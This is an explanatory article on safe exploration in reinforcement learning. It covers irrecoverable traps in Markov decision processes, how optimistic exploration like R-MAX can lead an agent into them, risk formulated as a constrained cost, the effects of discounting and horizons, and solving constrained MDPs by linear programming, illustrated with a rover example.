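# Constrained Markov decision processes and exploration that avoids unrecoverable states

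## Markov decision processes, traps and why trial and error assumes mistakes can be undone

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trying actions and observing the rewards that follow. The agent improves by learning from its mistakes, but some mistakes leave it no chance to improve. For example, a robot helicopter that crashes while learning to hover will not fly again. Safe exploration is the study of how an agent can learn when such mistakes are possible, and it has two main formal approaches. The first limits harm. Its standard form is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, in which the agent maximises expected reward while keeping one or more expected costs under fixed limits. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) proposed the second approach in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. It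 allows the agent to explore only in ways that leave it able, with a chosen probability, to return to its starting point.

Both approaches build on the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

### A rover on uneven ground

A rover moves along a row of four squares. From west to east, they are a plain, the home square where the rover starts, the rim of a crater, and the crater floor. The first three have height 3 and the floor has height 1. The rover can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, the rule Moldovan and Abbeel used in their simulated grid worlds. It can therefore slide from the rim to the floor but never climb back.

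The rover's state is the square it stands on. Its actions are to drive west, drive east or wait. A transition probability, written p(s′ | s, a), is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Driving east from home takes the rover to the rim with probability 0.95 and leaves it at home, wheels spinning, with probability 0.05. Every other move has only one possible outcome, and a blocked move leaves the rover in place. Each step earns a reward of 2 points on the plain, where there are rocks worth measuring, and 0 everywhere else.

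A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, to take in each state. Its value from a given state is the expected total reward from following it from there. Because an endless sum of rewards may be infinite, researchers commonly discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1. At γ = 0.9, staying on the plain forever has a value of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 points. The same plan has a value of 18 from home, which is one step away, and every policy has a value of 0 from the crater floor.

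The main alternative to discounting is to maximise the average reward per step. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, note that averaging conveniently lets a learner recover from its "youthful mistakes", because a poor start doesn't affect an average over infinitely many steps. With discounting, early losses permanently reduce the total. But even under averaging, the rover can recover only if it can still reach the plain.

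### Destroyed, or stuck for good

An absorbing state is one that no action can leave. A trap is a state, or a set of states, from which the agent cannot get back to where good outcomes are possible. The crater floor is both because it is a single square. If it had twenty squares that the rover could move between but not leave, none would be absorbing, but together they would still form a trap. Whether a closed-off region is a trap also depends on what lies outside it. If the floor gave a reward of 5 points per step, sliding down would be the best move on the map, and the floor would not be a trap.

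Destruction is easier to model than getting stuck. The designer adds an absorbing state for "wrecked", and the end of the run shows that the agent has entered it. A stuck rover gives no such signal, because its motors and instruments still work and it earns 0 points a step, as it did at home. *TW-CRL* (2025), a paper on inferring rewards from demonstrations, describes a robot that must push an object to a goal and knocks it off the table. Such states typically have no label and carry no negative reward. Recognising one requires knowing that no sequence of actions leads out, which depends on the whole map and not just the current square. A cap on the probability of entering listed error states therefore misses unlisted traps, whereas requiring that the agent be able to return home covers both destruction and getting stuck.

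### Ergodic, unichain and multichain

Moldovan and Abbeel call an MDP ergodic if every state can be reached from every other state under some policy. Informally, this means that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". The rover's terrain is not ergodic because no policy leads from the crater floor to home, but it would be ergodic without the crater floor.

The terminology is not settled. Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*, call this property "communicating" and reserve "ergodic" for a much stronger one, under which every policy keeps visiting every state. Even a flat field does not meet the stronger condition if the rover is allowed to wait, because a rover that always waits stays on one square.

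The other standard classes depend on the agent's long-run behavior under a fixed policy. A state is transient if the agent eventually leaves it for good, and recurrent if the agent keeps coming back to it. In a unichain MDP, every policy has a single group of recurrent states, so the long-run average does not depend on the starting point. Kearns and Singh use "multichain" for any MDP that is not unichain, while *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) uses it for the general class that contains all the others.

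| Class | Condition | Can it contain a trap? |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodic, strict sense | Every policy keeps visiting every state | No |
| Communicating ("ergodic" for Moldovan and Abbeel) | Some policy leads from any state to any other | No |
| Unichain | Every policy has one group of recurrent states | Only one that no policy can avoid |
| Weakly communicating | One set of mutually reachable states, plus states that every policy leaves for good | Only one that no policy can avoid |
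| General multichain | None | Yes, and the policy may decide whether the agent enters it |

*Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) uses a quick test from earlier work, which says that an MDP whose moves have certain outcomes is unichain exactly when any two cycles share a state. Waiting on the plain and waiting on the crater floor are cycles with no square in common, so the rover's MDP is multichain. It would still be multichain if the crater were filled in, because waiting on the plain and waiting at home are also separate cycles. Conversely, a hillside so slippery that every policy ends at the bottom is unichain, even though the bottom is a trap. The unichain condition is therefore a poor guide to safety, although much of the theory of average reward relies on it. Checking for unrecoverable mistakes means checking which states can be reached from which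 others.

### The other meaning of "ergodic"

The theory of random processes also uses the word "ergodic" to describe averages. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) call a reward process ergodic when the average along one endless run equals the average over infinitely many parallel runs. Suppose a policy sends half of all rovers to the plain for good and the other half into the crater. The fleet averages 1 point per step, but in the long run each rover averages either 2 or 0.

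One example is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, with a 1% chance per trip that somebody destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip, compared with 80 for the safe route. But a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed, after 100 trips on average, so its long-run average is zero.

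A trap can violate both properties at once, which is why people confuse them, but neither implies the other. Baumann and colleagues also describe a gambler who stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round, while the most likely wealth shrinks by about 5%. The two averages therefore differ, but there is no trap, since a long enough run of heads would restore any loss. On the slippery hillside, every rover ends at the bottom earning 0, and the fleet's average also tends to 0. The two averages agree in the long run, but no rover can climb back, and safe exploration is concerned with this ability to recover.

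### How optimism leads into the crater

A learner that does not know the transition probabilities has to discover them, and the usual way to encourage this is an exploration bonus, an extra reward used only in planning for visiting poorly known states or trying poorly known actions. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) introduced the clearest example, the R-MAX algorithm. It needs an upper bound on the reward, R_max. Its initial model contains one fictitious state that gives a reward of R_max forever, and every action in every real state leads there with certainty. The agent computes the best plan in this model, follows it for a set number of steps T and records what happens. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough, it marks that state-action pair as known, replaces the pair's fictitious transition with the observed frequencies and plans again.

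The scheme is appealing because it limits how long the agent can do badly. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, for any margin α, over the next T steps either the agent's average reward is within α of the benchmark or the agent has a probability of at least α/R_max of trying an unknown pair. Since the number of unknown pairs is finite, the agent stops falling short after a number of steps that is polynomial in the size of the problem.

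Put the rover under this algorithm, with R_max = 10 and γ = 0.9. (Brafman and Tennenholtz average the reward over T steps instead of discounting it, but for any reasonably long T the choice comes out the same.)

1. At the outset every action is unknown, and each has a planning value of 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. Ties are arbitrary, so the rover may go over the edge on its first visit to the rim. Suppose it is lucky, and learns all there is to know about the plain, the home square, and waiting or driving west on the rim.
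2. One unknown action remains within reach: driving east from the rim. Seen from the plain, going there to try it is worth about 81 in the model, which is 100 discounted over two moves with a little off for wheel-spin. Staying on the plain is worth 20. The rover leaves the plain.
3. It drives east, slides to the floor and earns nothing.
4. On the floor all three actions are unknown, so each is worth 100 in the model. The rover tries them over and over until it has marked them all as known.
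5. The model of the floor is now correct. Every policy from there is worth 0, and the rover carries out an optimal one.

The rover never finishes learning about the edge. It has one observation of driving east from the rim, and R-MAX requires many. The proof uses at least (4NT·R_max/ε)³, where N is the number of states and ε is the tolerated error. For four squares, T = 20 and ε = 1, that comes to about 33 billion. A practical implementation would require far fewer, but the rover cannot make even a second observation. The same problem occurs outside toy examples. In Moldovan and Abbeel's simulated Martian terrain, the ordinary explorer promptly got stuck in a crater.

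### What becomes of the guarantees

Moldovan and Abbeel write that efficiency guarantees cease to hold once ergodicity fails. The R-MAX theorem, however, remains true in the crater example, because Brafman and Tennenholtz define a policy's value as its value from the worst starting state. On the rover's map that state is the crater floor, so the benchmark is 0 and a stuck rover meets it. Brafman and Tennenholtz defend this definition on the ground that a learner with no prior knowledge cannot guess which action at a first crossroads is ruinous, and can learn only about places it can sample repeatedly. They also concede that their results are mainly of interest where every state is reachable from every other. Kearns and Singh make the same adjustment for multichain MDPs, or alternatively ask only that the learner end up with a near-optimal policy for whatever state it is then in. None of these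 guarantees covers the reward available from home, which is what the rover's owner wanted.

Regret is the total reward a learner loses compared with following the best policy. If λ* is the best achievable average reward per step, regret after T steps is λ*T minus the learner's expected total reward. A learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than T, because its average reward per step then approaches λ*. For the rover, λ* is 2, and once it reaches the crater floor, its regret rises by 2 points every step forever.

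Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that regret need not exceed roughly DS√(AT) for S states, A actions and T steps. The diameter, D, is the average number of steps that the best route takes between the two states hardest to connect. The rover's D is just over 2 if the crater floor is left out but infinite if it is included, in which case the bound guarantees nothing. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, found that optimism can lead to high regret even without a trap. If the list of states includes some that no policy can reach, an optimistic learner may keep trying to reach them, and its regret grows in proportion to T. Their algorithm avoids this problem but assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can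 reach, which the rover cannot do.

One successful return is not always enough. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) describes an environment with two equally good loops joined by unrewarding moves, where the learner has to keep switching between the loops indefinitely. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) conclude that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that errors are recoverable. They argue that the least obvious version of this assumption is to measure regret only on the states the learner has reached. By that measure, a rover trapped on the crater floor incurs no further regret. They also use a two-action example to show that a learner needs at least one of such an assumption, prior knowledge or outside help.

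Prior knowledge usually enters as a belief, the agent's probability distribution over which MDP it is in. Moldovan and Abbeel give their simulated rover a belief in which each unseen square is equally likely to have any height from 1 to 5. A rover with this belief, standing on the rim at height 3, can calculate the risk of driving east. If the next square is at height 5, it is too high to enter, and the rover stays where it is. If it is at height 2, 3 or 4, the rover can enter and return. If it is at height 1, the rover can enter but not return, so the move has a one in five chance of being irreversible. R-MAX would give the move the same bonus whatever that chance was.

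## Writing the probability of catastrophe as a cost

To limit a chance like that, a planner has to compute it for a whole policy, not just one move. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) showed how to do this with the methods that reinforcement learning already uses for rewards. The designer lists the catastrophic states, called error states. The risk of a policy is the probability that it ever enters one, and Geibel and Wysotzki rewrite this probability as an expected total cost.

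### A cost charged exactly once

In their model, a run ends when the agent enters either an error state or a harmless final state, such as a goal. They add an absorbing state, η, and send the agent there from both kinds of state. The move from an error state to η costs 1, and every other move costs 0.

The proof is short. Nothing leads out of η, so a run can contain at most one move from an error state to η. The total cost of a run is therefore 1 if the agent enters an error state and 0 if it does not. The expected value of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it equals 1. So for a policy π that starts in state x, with cost c_t at step t,

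ρ^π(x) = P(the agent ever enters an error state) = E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …].

The process incurs the cost when it leaves an error state rather than when it enters one, so the formula also correctly gives a risk of 1 for a run that begins in an error state. The designer chooses a cap ω and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose risk is at most ω. This is a constrained Markov decision process with a single cost.

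Later work reuses this device. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) send the agent through one state with a cost of 1 and then into an absorbing state with zero cost. *Recovery RL* (2020) ends the run at the first violation, which has the same effect.

It matters that the cost is counted only once per run. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita et al., 2026) analyses a cost that recurs at every unsafe step. The expected number of unsafe steps is never less than the probability of at least one, so a cap on the number also caps the probability. But a policy can keep the probability below the cap while the expected number exceeds it. For example, a robot that enters a forbidden zone in 0.5% of runs and stays for ten steps each time averages 0.05 unsafe steps per run. It would violate a cap of 0.01,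 although its probability of entering the zone is only 0.005.

### Why they did not use variance

Most earlier work on risk in reinforcement learning concerned the return, the total discounted reward of a single run. Researchers penalised policies whose returns varied widely, or judged policies by their worst returns. Geibel and Wysotzki object to this focus on the return, using the example of a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure gets too high. The plant's yield is a natural reward, but they think it inappropriate to measure an explosion that may kill people in units of yield. A large negative reward for exploding would discourage explosions, but the operator still would not know how likely one was.

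A policy can also have low variance and high risk. A rover that always drives from the rim into the crater earns 0 points every time, so its return has no variance, but its risk is 1.

Some planning research constrains the probability of reaching a goal rather than the probability of reaching an error. Geibel and Wysotzki point out that these probabilities add up to 1 only if every run ends in a goal or an error. For example, a rover that waits safely at home forever never reaches either.

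### What a discounted cost measures

The equality between cost and probability holds only without discounting. Suppose that the rim of the crater is crumbling, and that a rover stationed there has a probability of 0.001 of sliding in at each step. Its chance of surviving n steps is 0.999ⁿ. This gives a probability of 0.63 that it falls within 1,000 steps, and since 0.999ⁿ tends to zero, it is certain to fall eventually. With a discount factor γ, a fall at step t costs γᵗ instead of 1, and the expected cost is

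0.001γ / (1 − 0.999γ).

At γ = 0.99, the discounted cost is about 0.09, so a policy that is certain to lose the rover would satisfy a cap of 0.1.

The discounted figure is an exact probability, but of the rover falling during a run of random length. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) prove in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* that a discounted safety measure equals the probability of staying safe until a random stopping time, where the run has a probability of 1 − γ of stopping after each step. At γ = 0.99 such a run lasts about 100 steps on average, and the rover's chance of falling in a run of exactly 100 steps is 0.095, close to the discounted cost.

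| Discount factor | Average length of run (steps) | Discounted cost of waiting on the rim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 10 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | about 100 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | about 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 0.9999 | about 10,000 | 0.91 |
| 1 | endless | 1 |

Discounting can also reverse the order of two policies. Suppose a second rover makes a single dangerous crossing, with a 10% chance of falling at the first step and no risk afterwards. Its risk is 0.1, while the risk for the rover on the rim is 1. At γ = 0.99, however, the discounted cost is 0.099 for the crossing and 0.090 for the rim, so the rim appears safer.

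*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) bounds how much discounting distorts the probability of an event in runs of at most H steps. The paper considers a payoff of 1 at the end of a run if the event has occurred, but the same arithmetic applies to a cost. The discounted value lies between γᴴ times the true probability and the true probability itself, so keeping the error below 0.01 over 1,000 steps requires a discount factor of about 0.99999. The paper also shows that discounting preserves the ranking of policies if every run has the same length and the payoff comes at the last step, because every policy's value then shrinks by the same factor. A designer could therefore delay the cost of a catastrophe until a fixed final step.

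Discounting remains common because it makes the risk easier to compute. Without it, the risk of a state equals the average risk of the states that may follow, and this equation may have more than one solution. If a rover waits on the plain forever, for example, the equation only requires the plain's risk to equal itself, so 0.5 satisfies it as well as 0. The true risk is the smallest solution. Li, Tang and Azizan show that with discounting, each round of updating multiplies any error by at most γ, so there is only one solution and repeated updating converges to it.

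Mestres and colleagues used a discount factor below 1 in their robot experiments because it worked better in practice, and they calculated how much this weakens the safety guarantee. With a target risk of 1% and γ = 0.99, their formula guarantees a risk of at most about 1.7% over 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps, the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Tightening the cap on the cost restores the 1% guarantee but also excludes more policies that would have been acceptable.

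### What the horizon decides

A designer can avoid discounting by counting catastrophes only up to a fixed horizon, usually the end of an episode (the run between one restart and the next). *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes such constraints as limiting the chance of catastrophe throughout the agent's "lifetime". That is correct only if the sum of costs covers the whole lifetime. If each episode carries an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 500 episodes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%, and the expected number is five. Keeping the total risk at 1% would require a cap of about 0.002% per episode.

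The 99.3% figure depends on the assumption of independence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of agents built on language models, gives the general rule that the probability of surviving N steps is the product of 1 − λ_t over those steps, where λ_t is the probability of failing at step t after surviving until then. Suppose one robot in a hundred has a fault that destroys it in the first episode, and the others never fail. A robot drawn at random has a 1% chance of being destroyed in its first episode and the same 1% chance over 500 episodes. To apply the 99.3% figure, a designer must have reason to think that each episode brings a new danger.

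Whether the total matters depends on how hard it is to restart. Five crashes in 500 episodes are harmless in a simulator, but with a single physical robot, the first crash prevents the remaining episodes. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) measured the effect of restarts during training on a simulated robot arm that learned to move objects on a table. The restarts put back objects that the arm could not retrieve. As the targets were moved closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95% for agents trained without restarts, but stayed at zero for agents trained with them. When a shelf was added within the arm's reach, objects left the table just as often, but no run ended irrecoverably.

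The choice of horizon therefore determines which policies can meet the cap. Over an infinite horizon, a policy with a constant, nonzero probability of catastrophe at each step has a total risk of 1. To meet any lower cap, the agent must make that probability fall quickly enough, for example by moving to a permanently safe state and staying there. Over a finite horizon, a policy can meet the cap even if the hazard continues, but the constraint doesn't count catastrophes after the last step. A rover with a 1,000-step limit could end on the crumbling rim, and its later fall wouldn't count toward its risk.

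The horizon also affects what an agent can learn. Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) that no algorithm can reliably learn near-optimal policies for infinite-horizon goals from a bounded number of samples in every environment, though such algorithms exist for finite-horizon goals. Infinite-horizon goals are harder because a tiny difference in probability can completely change the long-run risk. The rover's risk is 0 if its hazard is exactly zero and 1 if the hazard is one in a billion per step, but a million safe steps hardly distinguish the two cases.

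*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) describes earlier methods that recover guarantees by using extra knowledge, namely the smallest nonzero transition probability. If the rover's owner knows that any hazard must have a probability of at least 0.001 per step, about 4,600 safe steps on the rim are enough to rule one out with 99% confidence.

### Raising the weight on reward until the cap is reached

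Geibel and Wysotzki's learning algorithm needs no model of the transition probabilities. It extends Q-learning, in which the agent estimates the long-run value of each action in each state and corrects its estimates after every move. Their agent keeps two estimates, Q for reward and Q̄ for risk, and prefers the action with the highest ξQ − Q̄, where ξ is the weight on reward.

1. Start with ξ = 0. Reward then serves only to break ties, and the agent learns an approximately minimum-risk policy. If even that policy exceeds the cap, the algorithm has found no acceptable solution.
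2. Raise ξ slightly, keep the existing estimates as a starting point, and learn until the policy is stable.
3. Repeat until the risk from some starting state rises above ω, and keep the best policy that respected the cap.

When reward and risk have the same discount factor, a given ξ has the same effect as a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state. The algorithm therefore starts with an infinite penalty and lowers it as far as the cap allows, so the user chooses an acceptable probability of entering an error state instead of choosing the penalty.

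The first test was a six-by-six grid with eleven error states along two edges. One goal was next to the error states and another was in the far corner. With probability 0.21, a move took the agent in one of the three wrong directions. Reaching a goal gave a reward of 1, and the discount factor for reward was 0.9. The cap on undiscounted risk was 0.13 from every starting square.

The minimum-risk policy met the cap everywhere and had a mean value of 0.442. From some squares it headed for the more distant goal to stay clear of the edge. The policy that ignored risk had a mean value of 0.46 but exceeded the cap from two squares. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64, with a policy between these two that met the cap everywhere. This shows that the method works as intended, but the test was mild, since ignoring risk raised the mean value by only 4%.

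### Controlling a feed tank

The second test came from chemical engineering. A tank receives a fluctuating inflow and feeds a distillation column, which works best with a steady flow of 0.8. At each of 16 time steps, the controller chooses one of 21 outflow rates between 0.55 and 1.05 and loses reward in proportion to the squared deviation from 0.8. The tank level starts at 0.4, and the system enters the error state if the level leaves the range from 0.25 to 0.75.

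Reward and safety conflict here because the inflow is heavy at first. If the controller holds the outflow at 0.8, the level reaches 0.74 on average after four steps, so a slightly larger inflow than usual pushes it over the limit.

Geibel and Wysotzki compared their results with those of an optimisation method that Pu Li and coworkers published in 2002. That method relies on linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows, and it fixes all 16 outflows in advance. Geibel and Wysotzki trained one controller that also fixed its outflows in advance and another that could read the tank level. They trained each ten times and tested every policy on 1,000 runs.

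| Method | Squared deviation, cap of 20% | Squared deviation, cap of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Pu Li and coworkers, outflows fixed in advance | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, outflows fixed in advance | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned, reads the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The controller that reads the level did best under both caps, but it had information that the others lacked. Of the two methods that fixed their outflows in advance, the learned one did better under the looser cap and worse under the tighter one. The learned version of that controller was also less able to reach very low risks. Its safest policies kept the level within limits in 99% of runs on average, compared with 99.9% for Pu Li's method, and the lowest estimated risk in one training run was 0.021.

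A harder version of the task added limits on the concentrations of two substances and drew the inflow concentrations from a distribution with two peaks. The lowest risk the algorithm reached was 0.062, so it could not meet a cap of 5%. Geibel and Wysotzki suspected that a controller with more information, such as the inflow rates, could do better. A failure at ξ = 0 therefore does not prove that a cap is impossible to meet.

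The tank experiment also supported their argument against using variance to measure risk. They ran an existing algorithm that defines risk as variability of the return and has a setting that ranges from risk-seeking to risk-averse. At every setting, the algorithm held the outflow at 0.8. The return under that policy is always 0, the best possible, so it has no variance regardless of how often the tank breaks its limits.

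### The missing guarantees

For a fixed ξ and a finite number of states, the algorithm converges to an optimal policy for the weighted objective if reward and risk have the same discount factor. True risk is undiscounted, so reward must be undiscounted too. The proof then also requires either that every policy eventually ends the run, or that at least one does and every policy that does not incurs an infinite cost. The rover's map does not meet this condition, because the rover can wait on the plain forever and earn 2 points a step.

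When reward is discounted and risk is not, the agent may switch between policies indefinitely. Geibel and Wysotzki conjecture that the algorithm still converges if the agent can never revisit a state, though perhaps to an inferior policy. The agent could revisit states in the grid world, but the policy still settled because the corrections shrank towards zero. Discounting the risk as well restores convergence but understates the danger. As a compromise, Geibel and Wysotzki suggest learning with the discounted risk and checking that the undiscounted risk stays within the cap.

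Even perfect learning at every ξ might not produce the best policy under the cap. Suppose three policies have risks of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and values of 0, 4 and 10, and the cap is 0.15. The middle policy is the best one allowed, but it beats the first only if ξ is above 0.025 and beats the third only if ξ is below about 0.017. No ξ meets both conditions, so the algorithm goes straight from the first policy to the third. Since the third exceeds the cap, the algorithm returns the first, with a value of 0.

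The tank experiments also used neural networks to estimate value and risk over a continuous range of levels. Learning with such networks may diverge, so Geibel and Wysotzki offer no performance guarantee in advance, only an estimate from testing the finished policy. A low cap on risk requires many test runs. For example, it takes about 3,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.1%.

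The cap also does not apply while the agent is learning. The agent revises its risk estimates by observing which moves lead to error states, so it has to enter some. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) points out that an agent exploring at random must visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) presents a method that guarantees the undiscounted risk stays under the cap both during and after training. The method calculates the lowest achievable risk from every state and blocks choices that would exceed the remaining allowance. It needs the safety-relevant transition probabilities before training starts.

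## Altman's constrained Markov decision process and how it is solved

Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm can miss the best policy under a cap because it tries one weight at a time and considers only policies that pick a single action in each state. A designer who knows the transition probabilities can solve the constrained problem exactly by calculating how often the agent should take each action in each state, then working out the policy from those frequencies.

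### The definition

A constrained MDP (CMDP) is an MDP in which actions have costs as well as rewards. Taking action a in state s earns a reward r(s, a) and incurs K costs, d₁(s, a) to d_K(s, a). Each cost has a cap, q₁ to q_K, and μ(s) is the probability that a run begins in state s. The problem is to find the policy π that

maximises R(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

subject to D_k(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ d_k(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ q_k for every k from 1 to K.

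The costs can have different units. A rover could have one cap on its energy use and another on its risk of falling. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Dong and Wang, 2021) lists applications in routing telecommunications traffic, scheduling hospital admissions and planning infrastructure maintenance.

Each cap applies to an average over all runs from the start. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out that runs below a cap can therefore offset runs above it, so a policy may meet its caps and still behave unacceptably after certain histories.

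Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) sets out the theory of these problems. For a finite number of states, it characterises the visit frequencies that policies can achieve, identifies simple classes of policies that include an optimal one, and shows how to find an optimal policy by solving a linear program. It then derives the dual program, which assigns a multiplier to each cost constraint. Later parts extend the results to infinitely many states. The general approach is older than the book, and Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, trace its modern form to work by Vivek Borkar.

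Altman showed that the search can be limited to stationary policies, which base each choice only on the current state. For every policy that uses the whole history of the run, there is a stationary policy that does at least as well on the reward and on every cost.

### From policies to a linear program

The occupation measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of times that it takes each action in each state:

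x(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

One policy for the rover on the four-square map is to drive west from home and then wait on the plain forever. The rover drives west only at the first step, so x(home, west) = 1. It waits on the plain at every later step, so with γ = 0.9, x(plain, wait) = 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. All other entries are 0. The plain gives 2 points a step, so the policy is worth 2 × 9 = 18 points, the same value as before.

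The same calculation works for any policy. The policy's value is the sum of r(s, a)x(s, a) over all states and actions, and its k-th expected cost is the sum of d_k(s, a)x(s, a). Both are linear in x, even though they depend on the policy in a complicated way.

The numbers in x must be consistent with one another, because the agent can act in a state only if it started there or arrived there from somewhere else. For every state s′,

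Σₐ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ p(s′ | s, a) x(s, a).

The left side is the discounted number of visits to s′, and the right side is the chance of starting there plus the discounted number of arrivals. For the plain, the equation is 9 = 0 + 0.9 × (1 + 9). Altman proved that a nonnegative x is the occupation measure of some policy if and only if it satisfies all the equations.

The CMDP therefore becomes the following problem:

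maximise Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to the flow equation for every state,

Σ d_k(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ q_k for every cost, and

x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

This is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which standard software can solve. To recover the policy, the designer divides each entry by the total for its state:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σₐ′ x(s, a′).

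If the agent never visits a state, the total is 0 and the choice of action there doesn't matter.

The division matters because averaging two policies is different from averaging their occupation measures. If half of all rovers drive to the plain and the other half wait at home forever, for whom x(home, wait) = 10, the average occupation measure is 0.5 for driving west, 5 for waiting at home and 4.5 for waiting on the plain. This mixture is worth 9 points. Dividing 0.5 by the home square's total of 5.5 gives a probability of 1/11 of driving west, and a single rover that drives west with that probability at each step at home is also worth 9 points. Averaging the two policies would instead give a rover that tosses a fair coin at each step at home. It would leave much sooner and be worth about 16 points.

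### Costs without discounting

The probability of ever entering an error state is an undiscounted cost, so capping it requires the same program with γ = 1. Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013), in *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes Under Constraints*, describe two difficulties with this. The first is that the expected number of visits to a state may be infinite, as when a rover waits on the plain forever.

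The other is that the program may have solutions that match no policy. Suppose a lander picks up the rover from home at the first step, which ends the run. The rover never visits the plain, but at γ = 1, x(plain, wait) = 100 still satisfies the equations. The flow equation for the plain only requires arrivals to equal departures, and each wait counts as one arrival and one departure. The program would therefore add 200 points to the plan's total for these waits. At γ = 0.9, the equation becomes x = 0.9x, which only x = 0 satisfies.

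The usual remedy is to assume that the MDP is absorbing, which Piunovskiy and Zhang define as having an absorbing state with no costs that the agent reaches in finite expected time under every policy. The program leaves out visits to this state, so the remaining visit counts are all finite. Geibel and Wysotzki's extra state η can serve as this absorbing state if every policy reaches a goal or an error state in finite expected time.

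Discounting is equivalent to ending the run at random, so a discounted MDP is a special case of an absorbing one. Sometimes runs really do end at random. For example, if the rover's battery has a 0.1% chance of failing for good at each step, a discount factor of 0.999 gives the exact probability that the rover falls during its working life. A fixed horizon also makes every run end, but the designer then has to treat each combination of state and time step as a separate state, so a horizon of 1,000 steps makes the program about 1,000 times larger.

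Weaker assumptions can be enough. Piunovskiy and Zhang allow policies that never end the run, provided that costs are nonnegative and such policies are not optimal. Dufour and Piunovskiy do not require the MDP to be absorbing. They prove that, under technical conditions, if the linear program has an optimal solution, some stationary policy is optimal and achieves the same value. One condition is that the program for each objective, without the caps, has a finite value. The rover's map does not meet this condition because its total reward has no limit.

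### Two routes and a cap

Suppose a rover can take a safe route or a fast route to its target, after which the run ends. The safe route has a reward of 1 and no risk of catastrophe. The fast route has an average reward of 10, counting the runs that end in catastrophe, and a risk of 0.05. The cap on risk is 0.01.

The linear program has two variables, the probabilities of taking each route:

maximise x_safe + 10x_fast

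subject to x_safe + x_fast = 1, 0.05x_fast ≤ 0.01, and both variables at least 0.

The cap limits x_fast to 0.2, so the best policy takes the fast route one time in five and is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. If the rover had to take the same route every time, only the safe route would meet the cap, and the rover would earn 1.

An ordinary MDP never needs this kind of randomness. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008), in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, explain why geometrically. The achievable occupation measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces in many dimensions, and its corners are the occupation measures of the non-randomised stationary policies. A linear objective always has an optimum at a corner. A cap removes part of the polytope and creates new corners along the cut. In the two-route problem, the polytope is a line from "always safe" to "always fast", and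 the cap cuts it one fifth of the way along.

Counting the nonzero variables in the linear program limits how much the agent needs to randomise. A linear program with m constraints besides nonnegativity has an optimal solution with at most m nonzero variables. The CMDP's program has one flow equation per state and one constraint for each of the K caps. If the agent visits every state, each state needs at least one nonzero variable, which leaves at most K for additional actions. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, proved this bound for a countable number of states, showing that some optimal stationary policy uses at most K more actions than a policy that doesn't randomise. With one cap, the agent needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions.

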